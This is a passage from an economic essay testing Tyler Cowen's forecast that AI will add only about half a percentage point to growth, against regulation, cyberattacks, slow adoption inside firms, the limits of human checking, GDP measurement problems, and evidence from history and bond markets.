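Surnow's *Who Pays?* explains that courts have not yet settled when AI developers are liable for what their models do. Until they do, insurers will find it hard to price the risk. Clear rules could let AI companies buy insurance as carmakers do, so the need for a liable human seems more likely to delay growth than to limit it permanently. Legislators could still make that need permanent if voters wanted them to.

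### Opposition as AI changes daily life

Cowen told Patel that he expects much more opposition to AI once it "starts changing what the world looks like". He thinks it will come mainly from parents who see the benefits of AI but raised their children for a different kind of world, rather than from people who fear a catastrophe. He called this a coming "massive fight" and said he had no prediction of how it would go. That leaves a gap in his forecast that growth will rise by only half a percentage point.

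Polls show widespread unease but only partly fit his prediction. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 50% in 2025, although the share who had used ChatGPT had roughly doubled since 2023. Wider use did not by itself increase opposition, but few people had yet lost a job to AI.

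In 2025, 38 US states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Many of the state measures deal with narrow matters such as faked images, so the total is a poor guide to their effect on growth.

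Opposition to data centres has had more immediate effects. According to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, local opposition helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, the combined total was $98 billion. Residents usually object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Developers can often build elsewhere, so opposition has slowed the growth of computing capacity without stopping it. Opposition to AI in schools or hospitals would be harder to avoid, because those services have to operate where people live.

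### Damage from cyberattacks

Moll and Imas raise a different danger, that AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy economic value. AI helps attackers find software flaws and exploit them quickly. According to Surnow, the typical time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

The direct cost of cybersecurity looks small so far. In Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026), Cowen calls $100 billion a year a realistic estimate of the extra costs worldwide, which is a 20% increase in cyber costs but less than 0.1% of world GDP. This would lower the level of output rather than its ongoing growth rate. To take half a percentage point off growth every year, the annual damage would have to rise by about $600 billion each year.

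A rare disaster could be much worse than the average year. If an attack shut down a tenth of the US economy for five working days, it would destroy about 0.2% of a year's output, though firms would make up some of that later. Repeated attacks would do more lasting harm if they made firms afraid to connect AI to their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that poorly defended organisations across the economy will probably invest in security only after suffering substantial damage.

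Attacks could also lead governments to restrict AI, and fear of attacks already has. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models so abruptly that the company had to cut off access broadly, as Surnow recounts. Anthropic still released newer versions of both models that November. Such restrictions also keep the best defensive tools from many small and foreign firms. If a major attack led to years of these controls, the reduced use of AI could cost the economy more than the attack itself.

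### Whether restrictions could last

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could prevent explosive growth for several decades. A country that allowed AI to replace labour would gain enormous wealth and perhaps a decisive military advantage, so every government would have a strong reason to break an agreement to restrict it. Enforcement would also get harder as better software and chips made AI cheaper to train. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans.

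They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than nuclear power regulation. But arms control has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. However, nuclear weapons require rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI model once its files are public.

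Their argument is also about global explosive growth, which could begin in one permissive country. Cowen's forecast is about the United States, which could limit its own growth without any treaty. Countries have done this with nuclear power. Italy voted against it in 1987, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for three decades after 1978, while China built dozens. Giving up nuclear power was cheap because coal and gas could replace it, but giving up AI would cost far more if competitors could use it to produce most goods at a fraction of the price.

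Patel replied to Cowen that AI could also help people get through the rules, such as by writing the best reports the FDA has ever seen. The reactor company NuScale, for example, spent about $500 million and two million hours preparing a 12,000-page application for its first design, which US regulators certified in 2023. AI could do much of that work. But later that year, NuScale and its customers cancelled the first planned plant because its expected costs had risen too far.

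Better paperwork helps even less where officials want to refuse permission. Zoning has restricted housing in many cities for half a century, although builders have known how to build apartments all along. Existing homeowners vote in local elections, while most of the people who would move into the new homes don't. AI can improve planning applications, but it can also improve the objections to them. A British service called Objector already sells AI-drafted objections to residents.

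Competition between countries does little to loosen housing rules, because a flat in Shanghai is no use to someone who needs to live in San Francisco. It has more effect on the rules for Phase I clinical trials, which companies can move to Australia. Restrictions on AI are therefore most likely to last in housing, health care, schools and courts, where customers can't easily buy from abroad. To hold AI's contribution to economic growth to half a percentage point, restrictions would also have to slow software, finance and manufacturing, where firms can move work to countries with looser rules.

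## Slow adoption inside organisations

Even without legal barriers, firms may need decades to get much out of AI. An insurer can buy its staff access to a chatbot in a day, but to handle claims at a tenth of the cost, it has to change who does what, retrain people and replace old software. Some insurers will never manage this and will lose their customers to newer firms. Cowen told Sana's host that the best comparison may be electricity, which took 40 years. He expects AI to be quicker but finds the precedent sobering.

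### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, as David (1990) recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

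The design of the old factories explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners kept this system at first and used electric motors to turn sections of the shafts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. But that usually meant building a new factory while the old one was still usable, which was rarely profitable before the investment boom of the 1920s.

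Steam power had spread even more slowly. Newcomen built his pumping engine in 1712, but factories did not widely use steam engines until more than fifty years later, according to Jason Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress. However, early engines were heavy and burned a lot of fuel, so the delay is weak evidence of how long firms take to adopt a technology that already works well.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, so the acceleration added roughly one percentage point a year to total growth, twice Cowen's figure for AI. Averaged over the four decades to 1929, the gain was about a quarter of a point a year. Electricity was only part of the cause. David and Wright also point to cheaper power from regional utilities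 and to the end of mass immigration, which helped push real industrial wages 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can lower measured productivity before raising it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute this to how national accounts treat investment. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and for two years ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but the accounts mostly ignore it because nobody sells it. In the third year the ten return to their jobs and output rises to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the redesign.

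When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, such as reorganising a firm, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. This doesn't mean people were already enjoying the benefits, because an unfinished reorganisation doesn't yet give them more to consume.

Large companies show some signs of a J-curve for AI, in which profits fall before they rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that firms in the early stages of adoption are 1 to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while firms that have embedded AI deeply are about 6% more profitable. Only 5.7% of firms had reached that stage in 2025, up from 1% in 2022. But the study finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, and profitable firms may have more money to spend on AI in the first place.

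*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places software development at the bottom of a curve in which productivity dips before it rises, because programmers have AI tools but their methods for specifying and checking work lag behind. That may be right, but the dip alone doesn't show that a rise will follow, since a technology that never pays off would also begin with costs and no gains.

### How far firms have got with AI

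Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom a survey asks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a special set of questions from the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses of all sizes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts more recent answers by firm size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) also reports a survey of individuals, as does CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* The highest figure for firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

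| Group | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms with fewer than 50 staff | October 2026 | 21–24% | Willison |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| US individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
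| US workers, any AI on the job | August 2026 | 55% | CBS News |
| Firms in four countries | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

AI adoption is rising quickly among large firms, from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. A year earlier it had seemed to stall, when Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported a sharp fall at the largest businesses, based on an older and narrower survey question. Adoption across all firms has grown more slowly. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the share using it was still between 17% and 20% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

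Consumers adopted AI much faster than organisations did. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported about 800 million weekly users less than three years later. A person can start using a chatbot without asking anyone or changing anyone else's job. Many do so at work, and Bonney and colleagues find firms where workers use AI even though the company has not adopted it.

Most business use of AI is still shallow. According to TechInformed, 57% of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Bonney and colleagues find that 66% use it to help people with their tasks, while only 2% report cutting jobs. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone in a firm did the same, and AI doubled what they got done in that time, output would rise by less than 4%.

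Firms that have adopted AI are using it more, though. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for business customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers. OpenAI employs or paid all five researchers. The volume of text is also a poor measure of its value.

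Measured effects on output remain small. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The blog post *High hopes* puts the average gain at about 0.3% in total. Individual workers report bigger improvements. TinyFish's *adoption rate is a dashboard metric* cites a study of tens of thousands of engineers in which those who adopted AI completed about 24% more code changes, though its authors warn that this is not the same as delivered value.

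The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or almost half a percentage point a year. American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.7 points a year. These forecasts come close to Cowen's, but they partly reflect job cuts. Across the four countries, executives expect output to rise by only 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. GDP would rise by the full productivity gain only if the displaced workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere.

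### Whether people waste the extra intelligence

Another reason Cowen expects little from better models is that he expects people to become the worst performers in teams that combine humans and AI. Similarly, in basketball, opponents can keep attacking the worst defender, so improving the other four players may not help much. Someone who can't tell how much better a new model is can't make full use of the improvement, so much of the extra intelligence is wasted.

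Experiments give some support to the idea that better models are wasted when a person makes the final decision. TinyFish reports that in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations. Adding the person made results worse when the AI was already better at the task. This is also a reason to let the AI decide alone, and better models would then no longer be wasted.

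The O-ring model, which Cowen relies on, supports the same conclusion. Because one poor worker can spoil the work of nine good ones, employers gain most by grouping their best workers together. An owner with nine excellent AI workers and one human would have a strong reason to replace the human.

Cowen also argues that wages rise only modestly with IQ, which suggests that adding intelligence doesn't dramatically raise productivity. He cites no study, but the claim about wages is broadly right. Garett Jones and Joel Schneider noted in 2010 that many studies find wages about 1% higher for each extra IQ point. At that rate, someone 15 points above average, just inside the top sixth, would earn about 16% more than someone of average IQ.

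However, wages measure only what the worker receives, and other people often get most of the benefit of a good idea. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. The IQ scale also can't be extended to superintelligence, because scores rank people against one another. Fewer than one person in 70 billion would score 200, so the scale has no meaning far above that. If the 1% rule held up to 200, a worker with that score would earn 2.7 times the average.

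The bigger problem with the wage evidence is that people differ much less from one another than AI could differ from them. A brilliant employee still works about 2,000 hours a year and depends on ordinary colleagues, whereas a superintelligent AI could run as thousands of copies and do the colleagues' work too. The wage evidence is a reasonable guide to what a cleverer assistant adds to an otherwise human office, but we can learn little from it about an office with no humans.

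### Checking the machines' work

People might have to stay in order to check what AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking becomes the scarce step once AI can do most work cheaply. In their model, firms automate a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. The result is reliable only if somebody can also afford to check it, at a cost of

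*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long mistakes take to show, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. If *w* is 100 and *t* is 10, checking costs 500 when *S* is 2 and 200 when *S* is 5. A firm willing to pay 300 could use the second checker but not the first, unless the second also demanded a much higher wage.

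More computing power makes AI's work cheaper but doesn't lower the cost of checking it. Catalini and colleagues' main result is that AI can eventually do all tasks at a profit, but the share it can do reliably can't exceed the share people can afford to check. That share might shrink, because juniors who no longer do routine work don't gain the experience to check it. Firms may still use AI work that no one has checked, since they keep the profits and other people bear much of the harm.

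Catalini and colleagues describe human checking as a strict cap on the value of AI's output, but their equations imply a weaker limit. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between checked AI work and human judgement. Scarce checking therefore slows growth in their model, but it would impose a ceiling only if the elasticity were below 1. If checked work and human judgement contribute equally to labour, and labour earns two thirds of income, a thousandfold increase in checked work would make output ten times as large with no increase in human judgement.

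Checking also doesn't have to grow as fast as output. If an insurer finds no mistakes in a random sample of 300 claims, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its claims contain one, whether AI handled ten thousand of them or ten million. Sampling works badly for rare disasters, because to show that fewer than one decision in a million is catastrophic, a firm would need to check about three million decisions and find no catastrophes. AI could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Human checking is therefore more likely to hold back AI in aviation or surgery than in bookkeeping.

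### Firms that run without staff

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades to have a large economic effect, as steam, electricity and personal computers did. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he quotes Andrew McAfee's reply that generative AI will take effect faster because it spreads over the internet and people can instruct it in ordinary language. Both features make AI easier to obtain, and its use has spread quickly. They do much less to help firms reorganise, which may be why output has barely changed.

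A more important difference is that a superintelligent AI could help redesign the organisation that adopts it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. It could study a firm's procedures, write the software to connect its systems and train the staff. Cowen says that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring teams to teach businesses how to use AI, and that in most sectors nobody yet knows how. Superintelligent AI should be able to supply that knowledge. It would have more trouble with workers who don't want to relearn an entire job at 40. Cowen compares managers' reluctance to impose such changes with their reluctance to cut wages.

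New firms can avoid this problem by never hiring the staff. Steven Byrnes argues in *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai* that very capable AI would resemble a growing population more than a tool. A growing population produces and buys more of almost everything, and he expects the same of a growing number of AIs. If so, the spread of AI would not depend on existing employers finding a use for it. Cowen accepts that some sectors will run without people, but he doesn't think most of the economy will in the next 20 or 30 years.

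AI-run firms could most easily enter markets where the work is digital and customers can judge the result and easily switch supplier, such as software, translation, online advertising, bookkeeping and customer support. Licensing makes healthcare, education and law harder to enter, and restaurants and builders would still need human workers or robots. No start-up can replace a government department. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning which finds that, so far, new firms built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. These firms still employ people.

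Cowen says that start-ups can take a generation to displace incumbents. Online retailers took about that long to grow from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to 16% in 2024. Ride-hailing was much faster. Uber arrived in New York in 2011 and was providing more trips than the city's yellow taxis by 2017. Displacement can also account for most of an industry's progress. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all the productivity growth in American retail during the 1990s came from new stores displacing less productive ones.

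Suppose AI-run firms entered finance, information and business services, which make up a quarter of US GDP, and produced twice as much as existing firms from the same inputs. If they gained two percentage points of market share in these industries each year, they would add half a point to GDP growth, even if no existing firm improved. They would add only 0.15 points if they spread at the pace of online retail, which gained about 0.6 points of market share a year, and two points if they gained eight points a year, roughly the pace of ride-hailing in New York.

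### What a long delay would do to growth

Slow adoption postpones growth, so it can be faster in later decades than in the first. Suppose AI spreads as electric motors did, from 5% of the economy to 50% after 20 years, 81% after 30 and 95% after 40, and that output rises in proportion. The table shows how many percentage points this would add to annual growth in an economy that otherwise grows by 2%.

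| Period | If full use makes the economy 25% larger | If it makes it twice as large | If it makes it ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Years 11–20 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Years 21–30 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Years 31–40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Adoption at the speed of electricity would therefore add Cowen's half a percentage point to annual growth only if full use of AI made the economy about a quarter larger. That is close to the 19% gain in the weak-link model with σ at 0.3, which assumes displaced workers produce nothing else. If AI could eventually make the economy ten times as large, adoption at the same pace would add almost five percentage points a year.

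Late adopters would also get better AI than early adopters did, so growth in the later decades could be higher than in the table. Cowen himself expects AI to spread faster than electricity. If adoption followed the same path over 20 years instead of 40, the averages would rise to 1.0, 3.2 and 10 points.

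## What GDP fails to record

Slow adoption delays AI's benefits, but some benefits may never appear in the growth figures. Cowen told Sana's host that people will look back in 30 years and feel they have lived in "two completely different worlds", although he expects GDP growth to rise by only half a percentage point. Both could be true, depending on how statisticians calculate growth.

### How statisticians calculate real growth

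Total spending rises when people buy more and when prices go up. To measure inflation-adjusted growth, statisticians have to separate the two. BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a handbook chapter from the agency that compiles US GDP, shows how, using an imaginary economy that sells only fruit.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 at $0.20 | 20 at $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 at $0.10 | 20 at $0.20 |
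| Total spending | $5 | $9 |

At year 1 prices, the fruit sold in year 2 is worth $6, so output has grown by 20%. At year 2 prices, it has grown by only 6%, from $8.50 to $9. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two results, which gives growth of 12.7%. It repeats this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together. For small changes, the method amounts to

*g* = Σ *wᵢgᵢ*

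where *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of product *i* and *wᵢ* is its share of spending.

A product can become far more plentiful without raising GDP much. Suppose people spend $1 of every $1,000 on translation. Each year the number of translations doubles and the price of each halves, while everything else stays the same.

| Year | Translations | Price of each | Spending on translation | Real GDP |
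|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $0.50 | $1 | $1,000.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $0.001 | $1 | $1,007.50 |

A thousandfold increase in translations adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. If BEA valued every translation at the original $1, the economy would appear to have doubled, but nobody would have bought a thousand translations at that price. The effect on growth depends on translation's share of spending. If that share were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same increase would add about 0.75 points a year, more than Cowen expects from all of AI.

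AI itself accounts for a small share of spending but is growing extremely fast. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching about $250 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, in 2025. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, they estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. If the Bureau of Economic Analysis used that adjustment and treated all of this output as final products, AI alone would have added about four percentage points to GDP growth in 2025.

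That figure greatly overstates what the statistics miss. The adjustment measures how much computing ability a dollar buys, but Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) points out that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Firms also buy much of this AI to make other things, and GDP includes only the finished products.

### New cures, free services and time saved

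BEA's method compares a product's price across two years, so it works badly for something nobody could buy in the first year. Cowen gives the example of a cure for pancreatic cancer. He says its price falls from infinity to some finite sum, and no one knows how to turn that into a sensible growth rate. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives the historical example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

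GDP includes what patients and insurers pay for a new cure, which may be far less than the cure is worth to them. A cure could even reduce health spending if it replaced years of expensive treatment. Murphy and Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans. At an interest rate of 3%, that is equivalent to $1.5 trillion a year, or about 12% of US GDP at the time. If that gain were spread over 30 years, it would be equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

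Free services cause a similar problem, because a free chatbot adds no consumer spending to GDP. To estimate the value of AI tools, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered Americans money to give them up for a month. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50, which implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year beyond what people pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, put the benefit at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion a year later, an increase equal to about 0.2% of GDP.

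But a few enthusiastic users account for most of that total. The median user wanted only $11.40. If all 115 million users had given that answer, the March benefit would be about $16 billion.

A different method also suggests that the missing growth is modest. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as payment to users for watching advertisements or handing over data, and value it at what it costs to produce. Including all such content, from television to chatbots, would have raised US growth by 0.09 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022 and by 0.22 points a year between 2022 and 2025. The missing growth has therefore risen by only about 0.13 points a year since chatbots appeared.

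Time saved at work can also go unrecorded. Cowen describes an office worker who uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours and spends the rest of the time on leisure. The employer gets the same memo for the same pay, so GDP doesn't change. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) cites a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that users of generative AI save about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. If half of all workers saved that much and took all of it as leisure, the time would be worth about 1.8% of GDP at their current wages.

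That would be a one-time gain, equal to less than four years of Cowen's extra half a percentage point of annual growth. The estimate may also be too high, since most people value an idle hour at a desk less than an hour at home. Some of the hidden benefit could also turn into recorded output later, once managers notice that memos take less time to write.

### Why a better future could have lower growth

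Surveys could in principle put a value on new cures, free services and leisure. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that a deeper problem would remain. GDP growth measures prosperity reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions at every income. But tastes differ, and budget shares change with income. Billionaires, for example, spend a much smaller share of their money on food than poor people do.

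To show what can go wrong, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food. Food output and GDP both grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances, once established, grows by 1% a year. Food production continues as before, so people are better off than they would be without quartets.

But there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy food. As it becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, which stays scarce, and GDP growth gradually falls towards 1%, as in cost disease. If music's share of spending rose steadily to 80% over 50 years, GDP would reach 5.3 times its original level, compared with 11.5 times if nobody had invented quartets, even though people would have just as much food in both cases.

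If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls even further. People then have the same food as in a world that never had music, but GDP is much lower.

In this example, the slowdown comes from an invention that makes people better off. Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity in more familiar comparisons. At any given time, a country with a higher GDP can afford more food and music than a poorer one. Within one country, both become more plentiful over the decades. GDP becomes misleading when people compare possible futures with different inventions, as they do when forecasting the effects of AI.

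The example depends on new products growing more slowly than old ones. Trammell concedes that many new products, such as semiconductors, don't. He gives two reasons why slower growth could still be common. A wider range of products spreads researchers more thinly, so each product improves more slowly. Producers also learn by making things, so they learn slowly while a new product is expensive and they make few units of it.

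Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate, or about 20% a year for the United States, but he thinks far higher rates are also quite possible. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a wider range of growth rates, but not a reason to choose half a point.

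### Measuring the value of life instead

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes measuring living standards by how much people will pay to stay alive. Economists infer this from choices about risk. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with one more annual death per 10,000 workers, they value a life at $10 million.

That value can rise because life has become better or because people have become richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two. If people discount the future by 1% a year but need 5% interest to save another dollar, they must expect a dollar to be worth about 4% less to them next year. This leads to a simple formula:

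growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a life + discount rate − interest rate

Trammell and Jones estimate from preliminary figures that wellbeing in the United States grew by 2.3% a year from 1940 to 2024, becoming about seven times as high. They get 2.3% by adding a 1% discount rate to the 6.0% annual growth in the value of a life, then subtracting the average interest rate of 4.7%. The usual calculation from consumption shows that wellbeing only doubled.

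The measure would include new cures, free services and leisure without anyone having to list them, but it is too imprecise to replace GDP. An error of half a percentage point in the interest rate changes the result by as much as Cowen expects AI to add to growth. With an interest rate four points above the Treasury bill rate, the measure would show wellbeing falling by more than half since 1940. Even the preferred figures show a decline of 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, which is hard to believe given the arrival of the internet and much better treatment for heart disease. People may also value life more for reasons unrelated to wellbeing; Trammell suggests in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that some may have stopped believing in heaven.

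*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) proposes an older alternative that combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. This measure would capture longer lives and shorter working hours, but it still relies on inflation-adjusted consumption, so the invention of string quartets would distort it too.

### How much this explains

Cowen forecasts low recorded growth but thinks AI could still bring large benefits. In his February 2025 post, he wrote that slow sectors would reduce the "measured growth gains from AI". He told Sana's host that within about 40 years AI could help cure basically everything that kills people. GDP may not record such benefits, so growth of 2.5% would not show that AI had done little for people's lives.

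But gaps in the statistics can't explain why recorded growth would stay so low. People already spend heavily on housing, cars, meals and care. If machines made these several times as plentiful, GDP would rise quickly, so Cowen's forecast still depends on bottlenecks. Many of those bottlenecks would also hold back benefits that GDP doesn't record, such as the health gains from a drug that is still waiting for a clinical trial.

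The unrecorded gains estimated so far are also small compared with the disagreement over growth. Free content and time saved might together be worth several tenths of a percentage point of growth a year for a few years, while forecasts of 10% growth are 7.5 points above Cowen's. Cures for the major diseases could eventually matter much more.

Low recorded growth would limit tax revenue, because governments tax money that changes hands and can't tax the pleasure of a free chatbot or an afternoon off. Better quality adjustments would raise the official growth rate without raising tax revenue.

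Cowen says growth of 2.5% would be enough to fix America's budget problems. The federal deficit is about 6% of GDP, and the debt is about 100% of GDP. With 2% inflation and a deficit that stayed at 6%, the debt would eventually settle at about 155% of GDP if the economy grew by 2% a year, and at about 140% if it grew by 2.5%. Faster growth would help much more if the government spent no more than it would have without AI. Extra tax revenue would then cut the deficit to about 3% of GDP after 30 years.

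Longer lives would make it harder to restrain government spending on pensions. Americans who reach 65 now live about 20 more years on average. If AI added ten years to their lives and they retired at the same age, the government would have to pay their pensions for about 50% longer, with little extra recorded output to tax.

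## What past growth, markets and forecasters indicate

Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Americans adopted electricity, engines and computers in that time, and none of them had a lasting effect on the growth rate. The simplest forecast is that AI won't have a lasting effect on it either.

On this view, AI is only the latest invention needed to keep growth at 2%. Even Cowen's extra half a percentage point would then be unusual, though US income per person did grow by about 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, by the historian Angus Maddison's estimates.

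Davidson replies that 150 years is a short period of history. Maddison's 2001 estimates of total world output show how much growth had sped up before those 150 years.

| Period | World GDP growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9% | 38 years |
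| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% | 23 years |

An economist in 1820 who extrapolated from the previous three centuries would have forecast that world output would grow 0.3% a year. It grew about seven times as fast over the next 178 years.

The longer record also has weaknesses. The early figures are rough guesses, growth has slowed since 1973, and the earlier accelerations took generations. World growth has risen severalfold before, but there is no recorded case of it rising to 30% within a decade or two.

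No past period had machines that could do all cognitive work. The inventions of the past 150 years left people with plenty of essential tasks. In earlier centuries, growth sped up as the population grew, and Davidson expects AI to restart that process by supplying more workers. Which period is the better guide depends on how much human work AI can take over, which can't be inferred from past growth rates.

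### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices can indicate what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest.

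Economists call the simplest version of this argument the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

*r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *m* is zero and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, Cowen's figure of 2.5% gives 3.5%, and 30% gives 31%.

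Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with real rates calculated from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But the bond data start no earlier than 1985, and none of the four countries came close to growing 10% a year over a decade.

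Interest rates are also weaker evidence about unlikely outcomes than the Ramsey rule suggests. If investors see a 25% chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make people so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them, a bond that pays out in 30 years is useless to them in a quarter of cases. Its price therefore falls by a quarter, which raises its annual yield by only about one percentage point. A 10% chance raises the yield by 0.35 points, and a 50% chance by 2.3 points. Ordinary interest rates can therefore rule out that investors are confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with investors seeing a substantial chance of it.

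### What markets showed by late 2026

Cowen argued in early 2025 that market prices showed no sign of a coming transformation. Halperin took a similar view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March. The 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the time, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks growth of 10% or more would push rates up a lot, but an expected rise to 5% would be hard to detect.

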